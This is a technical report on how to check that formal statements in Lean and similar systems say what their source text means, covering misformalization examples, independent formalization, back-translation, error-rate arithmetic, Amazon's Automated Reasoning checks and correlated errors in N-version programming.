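# Checking that a formal statement says what was meant: independent formalization, back-translation, equivalence proofs and test instances

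## How a checked proof can prove the wrong statement

Formal verification means writing a claim in a language with exact rules so that a computer can check a proof of it. Mathematicians use it for theorems and engineers for software, and it has spread to company policies and statutes. The claim written in this language is called a formal statement. Translating an ordinary sentence into a formal statement is called formalization, or autoformalization when a language model does it. A formal statement is faithful if it makes the same claim as its source text. A well-formed statement that makes a different claim is a misformalization, and a correct proof of it proves the wrong claim.

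### Statement, proof and library

A proof assistant is a program that checks such proofs, and Lean is a widely used one. Every theorem in Lean has the same layout, which Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor illustrate in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* with the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2. The statement gives the variables (a and b are real numbers), then the hypotheses (neither is negative) and, after a colon, the conclusion (the inequality). The proof is a separate piece of text that follows the statement and must derive the conclusion from the hypotheses. An author who has no proof yet can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean accepts the theorem with a warning.

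Most formal statements use terms, such as "prime" or "perfect set", that are usually defined in a library. The definition becomes part of the meaning of every statement that uses it. Human experts review Mathlib, Lean's main library. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems, gives the example of "perfect set". When one of the collections was first released, Mathlib did not define the term, so the collection's makers wrote their own definition: a closed set equal to its set of cluster points. A later release uses the definition that Mathlib has since added. A mathematician can switch between the two definitions freely, but in Lean someone must first prove that they are equivalent.

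Lean's kernel, the component that decides whether a proof establishes a formal statement, works only on the statement and the proof. The English sentence being formalized often appears in the same file, as a comment above the theorem, but Lean does not check comments against code. The kernel therefore never compares the formal statement with the text it came from, and it could not, because the text has no exact meaning that a program could look up. Liehr and colleagues note that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks it means.

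### Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. The first line names the statement. The second introduces a, b, c and n as members of ℕ, Lean's natural numbers, followed by `n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`, which means that if n is at least 3, the two sides differ.

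The formal statement looks like the theorem but is false, because ℕ in Lean contains 0. When a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, the condition on n holds and the two sides are equal, since 0³ + 0³ = 0 = 0³. Adding the assumption that a, b and c are positive would repair the statement.

Lean compiles the two lines because a false statement can still be well formed, but no proof of it will compile. This gives some protection against the mistake, since anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail and may look for the reason. Buzzard's first question about AI-generated Lean code is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and he expects any mathematician who knows Lean to spot this mismatch by reading.

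An automated system may instead prove the negation of the formal statement. A real case similar to the Fermat slip came up in August 2026 on a mailing list about the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), in the thread *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026). An AI system had disproved a conjecture about positive integers with a counterexample that was not positive. The disproof was correct for the formal statement, which covered all natural numbers including zero, but it left the original conjecture open. The AI-generated summary of the proof included this caveat. One list member suggested a separate category, beside proved and disproved, for such results.

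Misformalizations are worse when somebody can prove them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a competition problem about an endless word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. An early formal version expressed "minimal" as the condition that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and a shift by zero places changes nothing, so in Lean zero is a period of every word. The assumptions therefore contradict the definition of a period. Anything follows from a contradiction, and a model proved the "theorem" in a few lines without using any combinatorics. The proof was valid, so Lean's kernel correctly accepted it. A statement that holds only because its assumptions can't all be true is called vacuous. The fix was to exclude zero from the numbers smaller than N.

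### The main kinds of misformalization

*Lean Atlas* (2026) calls this problem "semantic hallucination" and lists five patterns of it. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 types. The main kinds are below, with examples from the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues unless another source is cited.

- Lost or added assumption: a problem about 997 points in the plane asks for at least 1,991 different midpoints, but the formal version forgot to make the points distinct, and 997 copies of one point have a single midpoint. In the other direction, the formal version of a problem by Paul Erdős (number 124 in the standard list) at first carried an extra hypothesis that nobody intended, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026).
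- Wrong domain: subtraction in Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so t² − 12t + 180, which is 160 at t = 2, comes out as 180.
- Swapped quantifiers: "for every ε there is a δ" turns into "there is one δ that works for every ε", which is the difference between each lock having a key and one key opening every lock.
- Wrong definition: an Erdős problem asks about pieces of a group (a set with a multiplication-like operation) that together contain every element, and the first version in *Formal Conjectures* used a library notion under which the pieces need only generate the group.
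- Contradictory assumptions: a list of numbers has to rise strictly from first to last, and the last has to equal the first.

The problem with subtraction comes from one of several conventions that give every expression in Lean a value. Division by zero yields zero, and so does the square root of a negative number. In a December 2025 discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Bhavik Mehta pointed out that such conventions can make a reasonable-looking statement mean something it should not, but they cannot make Lean accept an incorrect proof.

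How often each kind of error occurs depends on who writes the statements. *Formal Conjectures* presents a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open research problems, and reports 291 misformalizations that its contributors have fixed. In 140 of them, the formalizer mistranslated the text, for instance by using a wrong quantifier or dropping a hypothesis. Another 103 came from overlooked features of Lean, such as ℕ including zero, and 9 came from misplaced brackets and similar slips. The remaining 39 (13%) originated in the source, so even a perfect translation of the words would have produced a wrong statement. In 23 of these, the author had relied on an unstated convention (one problem is interesting only for sufficiently large N), in 15 the problem had changed through repetition in the literature, and in one the source contained a mathematical mistake.

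### Four ways to catch a wrong statement

In independent formalization, several people or models formalize the same text without sharing their work, and someone then compares the results. A disagreement means at least one version is wrong or the text is ambiguous. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two formalizers can make the same mistake, such as overlooking the case of zero.

In back-translation, a person or model who has not seen the source text translates the formal statement into ordinary language, and a reviewer compares the result with the source. A round trip goes further by formalizing the translated text and comparing the two formal versions. Back-translation can miss the Fermat slip, because a translator may well write "for all natural numbers a, b and c", and a reader for whom the natural numbers begin at 1 will find nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues warn more generally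 that translating back can hide an error in the original formalization.

An equivalence proof derives each of two formal statements from the other. For simpler languages, an SMT solver, which decides whether any assignment of values makes a set of formulas true, can search for a case where the two statements differ. Often one of them is a reference statement that people already trust. Proving the two equivalent extends that trust to the new statement, but if the reference contains an error, the new statement has it too.

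Test instances check the formal statement against known answers on concrete cases. A search through small values quickly refutes the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but only if the search includes 0. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* add such tests to the collection, where 2,144 of the 7,559 statements only test definitions.

Of the four methods, only an equivalence proof needs a second formal version to exist beforehand. Independent formalization creates one, while back-translation and test instances can begin with a single statement. Another common method is to have a language model compare the text and the formula directly. All five methods share a basic limitation, which is that none starts from a formal account of what the author intended. If such an account existed, somebody could use a proof to compare the statement with it. But the account would itself be a formalization,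 and somebody would have to check it against what the author had in mind.

In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) define formalization relative to a criterion E, which specifies when a text and a formula mean the same thing in a given task. Since E refers to informal meaning, no program can apply it, so they add a second criterion V, a computable approximation of E. In one of their examples, the text describes a game in which a couple chooses between opera and football, and V queries the formal version for the payoffs of all four combinations and compares them with the right ones. For a game that small, V is nearly enough to establish that the formalization is correct. In another example, V only compares the final answer to a logic puzzle with the correct answer, so a wrong formalization can pass by reaching the right answer. Mensfelt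 and colleagues write that fully formal verification that a text and a formula are equivalent appears impossible even in principle. Each of the four checks in this report is a V, so its usefulness depends on how often it gives the wrong result.

### Error rates and base rates

A check can go wrong in two ways, by letting an unfaithful statement through and by rejecting a faithful one. Four figures describe how often it does so:

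- Recall is the share of unfaithful statements that the check rejects.
- Precision is the share of its rejections that are deserved, meaning that the rejected statement really is unfaithful.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful statements that it rejects.
- The accepted-error rate is the share of unfaithful statements among those it lets through.

Some papers treat faithful statements, rather than unfaithful ones, as the positives. Precision is then the share of accepted statements that are faithful, which is 100% minus the accepted-error rate, and recall is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

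Suppose a model produces 1,000 formal statements, 200 of them unfaithful, and a check rejects 90% of the unfaithful statements and 10% of the faithful ones. It rejects 180 unfaithful statements and accepts the other 20. It also rejects 80 of the 800 faithful statements and accepts 720. Of the 740 accepted statements, 20 are unfaithful, so the accepted-error rate is 2.7%. Of the 260 rejected statements, 180 are unfaithful, so the check's precision is 69%.

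Now give the same check a worse batch, with 500 unfaithful statements in 1,000. It lets 50 bad ones through and accepts 450 good ones, so 10% of what it accepts is wrong. Nothing about the check has changed. In general, if u is the unfaithful share of the batch, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

accepted-error rate = u(1 − r) / [u(1 − r) + (1 − u)(1 − f)].

| Unfaithful among 1,000 | Accepted | Accepted but unfaithful | Accepted-error rate | Precision of rejections |
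|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 788 | 14 | 1.8% | 59% |
| 200 | 740 | 20 | 2.7% | 69% |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 90% |

Anyone who relies on an accepted statement needs to know the accepted-error rate, which requires an estimate of u, the base rate. The first row of the table takes its estimate from *Formal Conjectures*, where an audit of 100 randomly drawn statements found at least 14 unfaithful. Humans had already reviewed these statements, so raw model output could easily be worse. The estimate also depends on what counts as an error. Seven of the 14 were minor shifts that left a valid problem at least as hard as the original, four could not be proved as stated, and only three weakened the intended claim. Someone who worries only about proofs of too weak a claim could put u at 3%. The imaginary check would then let through about 0.3%, provided it catches that kind of error as readily as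 the others.

Real checks can be much more lopsided than the imaginary one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models 92 problems with known labels and asked whether each formal statement contained each of six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the errors, but about three in four of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.24). The precision would probably be lower in a cleaner collection, because these problems came from places where people had already reported errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend such a model only as a first screen, to decide which statements a human expert should read.

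## Several models formalize the same sentence: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A company whose chatbot answers questions about refunds or parental leave needs to know whether the answers follow its written policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. The service translates the policy into logic once, then has several language models separately translate each chatbot answer. It approves an answer only if the translations agree and a solver can derive the answer from the policy. The service is a commercial use of independent formalization, and its developers have published error counts. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all at AWS, describes the system.

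### From a policy to a verdict

An and colleagues explain the steps with an invented admission policy for a park:

- Regular admission costs $50, and admission in the low season costs 75% of that.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount brings a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can cover up to half of the final admission fee with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%.
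- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season. The chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

Before anyone asks a question, a language model turns the policy into a list of variables and a list of rules. Each variable has a type and an English description. For example, `isLowSeason` is either true or false, and one rule sets the admission fee to 0.75 times the base fee when it is true.

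When the answer comes in, k language models (three in the published tests) each translate the question and answer into pairs of a premise P and a conclusion C, using the policy's variables. In the example, P states that the visitor is a senior, that it is the low season and that the visitor has $35.40. C states that the park does not allow entry. An SMT solver compares the translations with one another and then checks each pair against the policy rules. The main verdicts are:

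- Valid: the rules and P together entail C.
- Invalid: the rules and P together entail the opposite of C.
- Satisfiable: the rules and P leave C open, so it is true in some cases and false in others.
- Impossible: P contradicts the rules.

The service can also report that a text is too complex, has no translation into the policy's variables, or has translations that disagree, but only "Valid" counts as approval.

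The verdict on the park answer is Satisfiable. Without credits, the low-season fee of $37.50 is $22.50 after the discount, $32.50 with the processing fee and $35.75 with tax, which is 35 cents too much. With 15 credits, the discount shrinks to 25% and the fee before tax rises to $38.125. But the credits cover $15 of that and cost $9, so the visitor pays $32.125 before tax and about $35.34 after it. The solver returns one case of each kind. An and colleagues asked two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the answer directly, and both approved it. Each calculated the $35.75 but dismissed the credits because they reduce the discount, without calculating the total with credits.

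### How the service measures agreement

Each premise-conclusion pair gets a confidence score, which is the share of the k translations that support it. A translation T supports the pair if T entails "P implies C" and T does not contradict P:

confidence(P, C) = (number of translations T with T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P) / k,

where ⊨ means "entails" and ¬P means "not P". The second condition keeps out vacuous support: without it, a translation that ruled out P, say by putting the visit in the high season, would support every claim that begins "if P".

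One translation can entail another without being entailed by it. If one model extracts two conclusions from an answer and another extracts only the first, the fuller translation entails the shorter one, but not vice versa.

In the park example, all three models produced the same pair, so its confidence is 3/3. If one model had instead produced a pair in which the park allows entry, the service would have returned two pairs, with confidence 2/3 and 1/3. Neither would have met the default threshold of 3/3, so the user would have seen a "TranslationAmbiguous" finding instead of a verdict. According to *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a page in AWS's user guide, this finding shows up to two competing translations and up to two scenarios in which they differ.

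Some disagreements come from the text, as when a user asks "Can they take leave?" without saying who "they" are. Others come from the policy's vocabulary. In AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, one model records two years of service under `tenureMonths` and another under `monthsOfService`, two variables with the same meaning. Both translations are faithful, so this disagreement is a false alarm. A disagreement can also reveal a real error, since a model may enter "2 years" as 2 months instead of 24, or "5%" as 5 instead of 0.05. AWS advises customers to merge overlapping variables and include units and synonyms in the descriptions. It recommends lowering the threshold only as a last resort. Because all the models receive the same descriptions, improving the descriptions makes the models agree more often, but a wrong conversion in one could lead them all to the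 same mistake.

The park example shows that a translation can miss part of the meaning even when all the models agree on it. A person who asks whether $35.40 is enough wants to know if there is any way to pay. There is, so the chatbot's answer is wrong. The service treats the purchase of credits as an unknown fact about the case, so it reports Satisfiable rather than Invalid. Its logic has no quantifiers, so a translation cannot directly express "there is a way to pay". The difference is harmless here, because neither verdict counts as approval of the answer.

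A missing variable can cause a more serious error. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass as Valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. A Valid verdict covers only the parts of a text that the models translated. The service lists the parts it recognized but could not translate, and AWS tells customers to treat any such parts as a warning.

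*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agreement among five samples separates right translations from wrong ones, using 950 machine translations of logic problems. A translation equivalent to a trusted reference scored higher than one that was not about 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### What three translations changed

An and colleagues evaluated the service on ConditionalQA-logic, which they adapted from an existing collection of questions about policy documents. Answers in that collection often hold only under stated conditions. The adapted set has 377 valid question-answer pairs and 186 that are not valid. They made most of the pairs that are not valid by taking valid ones and removing a condition, negating the claim or merging contradictory conditions. They ran each of the 563 pairs three times, for 1,689 decisions in all, using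 policy rules that no human had corrected.

In this test, recall is the share of valid answers that a method approves, and the false-positive rate is the share of other answers it approves. The table compares three settings of the service with two alternatives from the same evaluation. One is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking) that judges the answer against the document directly. The other is LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic and takes a majority vote over the verdicts.

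| Method | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, all three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Service, threshold of two in three | 205 | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| Service, one translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge | 671 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% | 8.8% | 55.0% |
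| LINC | 76 | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 6.6% |

An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, here 1 − 10/1,689. Their target is at least 99%. They chose this measure over precision because a company with thousands of chatbot conversations a day wants to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the measure rewards a system for abstaining, so they also report recall.

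A program can get a high soundness score by approving few answers. One that approved nothing would score 100%. A program that ignored the text and approved 3% of the answers at random would approve about 51, 17 of them wrongly, and still score 99.0%. The useful figure for a customer who has just received an approved answer is the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 10 of 179 (5.6%) with three translations and 27 of 344 (7.8%) with one.

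Most of the gain in soundness came from approving less often. Going from one translation to three cut wrong approvals by a factor of 2.7. The total number of approvals fell by a factor of 1.9, while the share that were wrong fell by a factor of only 1.4, from 7.8% to 5.6%. Withdrawing 165 of the 344 approvals at random would have left about 14 wrong ones, compared with the 10 that remained. The drop in the share of wrong approvals could also be chance, since there were only 37 wrong approvals in total and each question-answer pair is counted three times.

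The service approved 148 fewer valid answers and 17 fewer wrong ones, so it lost almost nine correct approvals for each wrong one it avoided. It also needs three model calls per answer, and a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. An and colleagues consider these drawbacks acceptable in regulated industries, where a false promise of a 0% interest rate does more harm than a referral to a human agent.

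Lowering the threshold to two in three recovers little of the lost recall, probably because AWS adds an ambiguity finding whenever any translation falls below the threshold, and ranks that finding as the most severe. One model's differing translation may therefore block an approval even when the other two translations match. But differences between translations explain only part of the low recall, because the service failed to approve 72% of the valid answers even with a single translation.

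The language model judge approved 622 valid answers, against 169 for the service at its strictest setting, and 7.3% of the judge's approvals were wrong. The judge misses the soundness target mainly because it approves so many more answers. A company that must keep wrong approvals below 1% of all requests would choose the service, but one that wants many usable answers might reasonably choose the judge if it can accept a slightly higher share of errors among the approved answers.

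AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define "verification accuracy". The closest published figure is soundness. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was only 42.4% with three translations and 50.2% with one, because the service withheld approval from many valid answers.

The share of wrong approvals also depends on how many of the answers are not valid. A third of the test answers were not valid, and a good chatbot should do better. If one answer in 20 were not valid, the same recall and false-positive rate would make about 0.6% of approvals wrong with three translations and 0.9% with one. This assumes that the service catches a chatbot's own mistakes as readily as it catches the altered answers in the test set, which An and colleagues list as an open question.

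None of these figures is an accepted-error rate for the translations themselves. Some of the wrong approvals may come from faulty policy rules, which extra translations of the answer cannot fix. A wrong translation can also lead to the right verdict, as in Singh and colleagues' example of a reversed comparison sign that leaves the solver's result unchanged.

When the service refuses an answer, the chatbot can use the solver's cases to rewrite it. In a trial on policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the service judged Valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. Incomplete answers improved most, because the solver's two cases show which condition is missing. The 46% counts the service's own approvals, so it does not show how many of the rewritten answers were correct.

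### The policy rules get only one translation

The service produces only one formalization of the policy. A language model splits the document into passages and formalizes each one, with a repair loop for malformed output. The service then merges variables with similar descriptions and combines the rules. Because there is no second set of rules to compare with, an error in the rules affects every later check, even when the translations of an answer agree.

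An and colleagues found such an error in Ryanair's refund policy. Near the beginning, the document states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and further on it lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The formalization turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions and added a separate rule that passengers denied boarding do get a refund. These two rules contradict each other for passengers denied boarding, so the service returned Impossible for a correct answer about them, which exposed the mistake. If the formalization had dropped the exception, the service would have rejected the correct answer as Invalid, and only someone who knew the policy would have noticed the mistake.

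AWS therefore leaves the checking of the rules to people and gives them several tools:

- A linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, reports unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules that share no variables. It can find the Ryanair contradiction but not a wrong number in an otherwise consistent rule.
- Structured English presents each rule through fixed templates such as "if … then …". This is a simple back-translation, and because no language model writes it, it cannot introduce a model's errors.
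- A fidelity report links each rule to the sentences that support it and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends showing it to the experts who wrote the document.
- Test cases come from the solver or from the user.

AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* explains how the two kinds of test differ. In one, the solver generates scenarios that the rules allow, and a reviewer decides whether each should be possible. If a policy requires 12 months of service for parental leave, a scenario with an eligible employee after 3 months reveals a missing or incorrect rule. No language model translates anything in this test, so a wrong result must come from the rules. But these scenarios can only reveal rules that are too loose, because a rule that is too strict removes legitimate cases before the reviewer can see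 them. The other kind of test, which consists of a question, an answer and an expected verdict, can catch rules that are too strict, although a failure may come from either the translation or the rules.

Since June 2026 the service can also use these tests to repair a policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a procedure that works out which changes a policy needs to pass its tests. After a repair, the same tests are weak evidence that the rules are right, because the system has fitted the rules to them. A customer would need new tests to check whether the rules work on other cases.

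An and colleagues measured the effect of human review on the Ryanair policy. The review took several person-hours, some of them spent on questions that the document leaves open, such as whether a passenger who does travel after a five-hour delay can claim a refund. Of 62 test answers, 44 were valid. With the unreviewed rules, the service approved 11 of the valid answers and 2 of the others. With the reviewed rules, it approved 20 valid answers and none of the others, so recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. Adding translations had also reduced wrong approvals, but it lowered recall. The sample is small, and even with no errors in 20 approvals, the true share of wrong approvals could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The reviewers had also used some of the tests while correcting the rules, and only about a third had been kept back.

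## Do independent versions make the same mistakes?

Requiring three translations to agree improved the reliability of Amazon's approvals much less than three independent opinions should have. Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago with N-version programming. In this method, which dates from the late 1970s, several people write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Like independent formalization, it relies on people who work separately making different mistakes. Because writing everything several times is costly, the method was used mostly in safety-critical systems such as aircraft. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap code from language models has revived interest in it.

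### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defense system. Each program takes in up to 100 radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor, using conditions such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

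Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

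To test whether chance could explain the gap, let P be the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input if failures are independent. The number K of shared failures in n tests then has mean nP, and

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

measures how far the observed number lies from that mean. A value above 2.33 rejects independence with 99% confidence. Here z was 100.51.

By the published counts, when one program failed, any particular other program failed on the same input 1.8% of the time, averaged over all pairs. If failures were independent, the rate would be 0.05%. Comparing two programs would still have exposed at least 98% of the failures, but it would have missed up to 36 times as many as expected under independence.

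About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, several students checked whether the angle they form is zero, forgetting that it can also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Like the forgotten zero in the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, it came from overlooking a special case. Four students made a different mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when a computer rounds its numbers. That mistake made programs fail together on only eight inputs, so people can share a misconception without producing the same wrong answers.

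Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, that students had written them without a disciplined process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used harder inputs. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part, and which had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

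Mark Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a shared failure even when the programs gave different wrong outputs, although a vote produces a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that must deliver an answer fails whenever most of its versions fail. Joseph's objection matters more for formal statements than it did for missile defense, because a person comparing two statements does not need an immediate answer. If both are wrong in different ways, the comparison still shows that at least one is wrong.

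In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote among three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. They concluded that nobody should calculate the benefit of extra versions by assuming that they fail independently, not that extra versions are useless.

### Hard items defeat agreement

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how people who never communicate can still fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers who would get item x wrong. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both get x wrong is θ(x)². Averaged over all items, the chance that both are wrong is

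E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average over items and Var for the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from item to item. Multiplying the two error rates gives only the first term, (E[θ])². The variance is what that calculation leaves out, and it is zero only if all items are equally hard.

Suppose two models each formalize the same 1,000 statements. Each has an 82% chance of error on 100 hard statements and a 2% chance on the other 900, so each gets about 100 statements wrong, or 10%. If their errors were independent across all 1,000 statements, both models would be wrong on about 10. Instead, both are wrong on about 68, nearly all of them hard. Both are right on about 868, and they disagree on the other 65 or so.

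If two wrong versions always match, the models agree on 935 statements, of which 68 are wrong. Agreement has lowered the error rate from 10% to about 7%, when independence would have lowered it to about 1%. Further versions help only slowly:

| Versions that must all agree | Statements accepted | Accepted-error rate | Accepted-error rate if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
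| 2 | 935 | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 903 | 6.1% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 851 | 4.4% | 0.002% |

The second version removes almost all the errors on easy statements. The remaining errors are on hard statements, which each additional model is also likely to get wrong.

These figures are a worst case, because wrong versions do not always match. If half of the double errors in the example matched, two versions would reduce the error rate to just under 4%. If a tenth matched, the rate would fall to 0.8%. The share of matching errors probably depends on the kind of mistake. Two people who both forget about zero will write the same wrong statement, but two people confused by a long definition can make many different mistakes.

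Adding voters can also make a majority vote more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee show that this happens on items that more than half of the programmers would get wrong. Something similar happened in *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026), which asked three small language models from different companies whether logical formulas matched English sentences. On one set of 27,255 deliberately corrupted formulas, Qwen2.5-7B rejected 98.4%, but a majority vote of the three models rejected only 64.9%. On a harder set, Qwen rejected 49.9% and the majority 26.8%. The other two models tended to accept almost anything, so they often outvoted Qwen. The result shows that using models from different companies does not by itself make their errors independent, although these models date from 2024 and were judging formulas rather than writing them.

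θ is hard to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail. Measuring θ is easier for formalization because errors are much more common. A few hundred labelled statements would be enough to estimate roughly how often two particular models both get a statement wrong, and how often their wrong versions match.

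### The same theorem in different words

An easy way to get a second version is to reword the text and give it to the same model. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, found that rewording affects how often Lean accepts the output. On a collection of university-level theorems, Lean accepted 37% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts from the original texts and 47% from paraphrases that Claude had written. With the same paraphrases, GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 10% to 7%. But Moore and Shah measured meaning only by how many words and symbols an output shared with a reference statement, and dropping a "not" from a formula can leave that score almost unchanged. Their results therefore don't show whether rewording changed the meaning or only the notation.

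Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Surface Sensitivity in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, reworded theorems by fixed rules, such as changing "if … then" to "whenever", and gave both wordings to four OpenAI models. Both outputs compiled in 602 of 3,899 pairs, and an automatic search for proofs found the two statements equivalent in all 602. Most of the differences came from outputs that Lean rejected. In one, the model had written `SimpleGroup`, which does not exist in Mathlib, instead of `IsSimpleGroup`. Such a disagreement is not evidence about what the text means, so anyone comparing formal versions should first discard those that do not compile.

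The perfect score of 602 out of 602 is probably an artifact of counting outputs as compiled only if they also matched the reference statement. Two statements equivalent to the same reference must be equivalent to each other, so every pair counted this way would agree. For every model and collection, the share of pairs in which both outputs compiled is identical to the share in which both matched the reference. It is less likely that every compiled statement from all four models was correct.

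One of the examples that Feng and colleagues print does show a change of meaning. The theorem says that for n greater than 1, the remainders modulo n do not form a group under multiplication. (In a group, every element has an inverse, which here is an element that multiplies with it to give 1.) OpenAI's o3 wrote that no group structure exists on the set of remainders when the text began "Prove that", and that some remainder has no inverse when it began "We show that". Feng and colleagues treat the first output as correct, because it matches the reference, and the second as too weak.

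In fact, the first statement is false and the second is true. In Lean, a group structure on a set can use any operation, and the remainders always form a group under addition, so the first statement fails. The second holds because 0 has no multiplicative inverse, and it matches the theorem exactly because multiplication of remainders meets all the other requirements for a group. The reference statement and o3's first output thus share a mistake, and both would have passed if compared with each other. o3 may have seen the reference during training, in which case the two were never independent. Comparing o3's two outputs would have exposed the problem.

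Such differences are useful, but rewording the text does not make a model's attempts independent. On a collection of competition problems, about 24% of o3's outputs compiled with each wording. If the attempts had been independent, both would have compiled for about 6% of the pairs. Both actually compiled for 21%, as one would expect if some texts are much harder for the model than others.

### Disagreement as a sign of an ambiguous text

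Two formal versions can also differ because the text has more than one reasonable meaning. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use disagreement between versions to find ambiguous requirements for medical devices. Their system, VERIMED, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalize each requirement five times, at a setting that makes the outputs vary. An SMT solver then searches for a case that one version allows and another forbids.

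Hall and Eiers tried VERIMED on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, and 12 of them (19%) produced formal versions with different meanings. Two of the requirements set thresholds for detecting air in the blood line, one for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min". The formal versions disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min, so the engineers have to decide which threshold applies at that rate.

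VERIMED first sends the question to a language model, which rewrites the requirement until all five samples agree. Afterward, none of the 64 requirements produced conflicting versions. This agreement shows that the new wording is clear to the model, but the model may have chosen the wrong threshold. The engineers see the rewritten text at the end and have to catch such a mistake themselves.

The experiment does not show how many of the 12 alarms were justified, because nobody labeled the requirements beforehand. Hall and Eiers also report that only 44% of all pairs of versions agreed. This is inconsistent with their other results, because the 52 requirements without any disagreement would alone account for 81% of the pairs.

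Agreement on those 52 requirements is weak evidence that the formal versions are faithful. All five samples come from one model and use the same list of 85 variables, so they can easily share an error. Some errors are unavoidable because VERIMED's logic describes the state of the machine at a single moment, so it cannot fully express a requirement that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped". All five versions could leave out "remains stopped" and still agree. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that a formalization can pass their checks and still miss part of the intended meaning.

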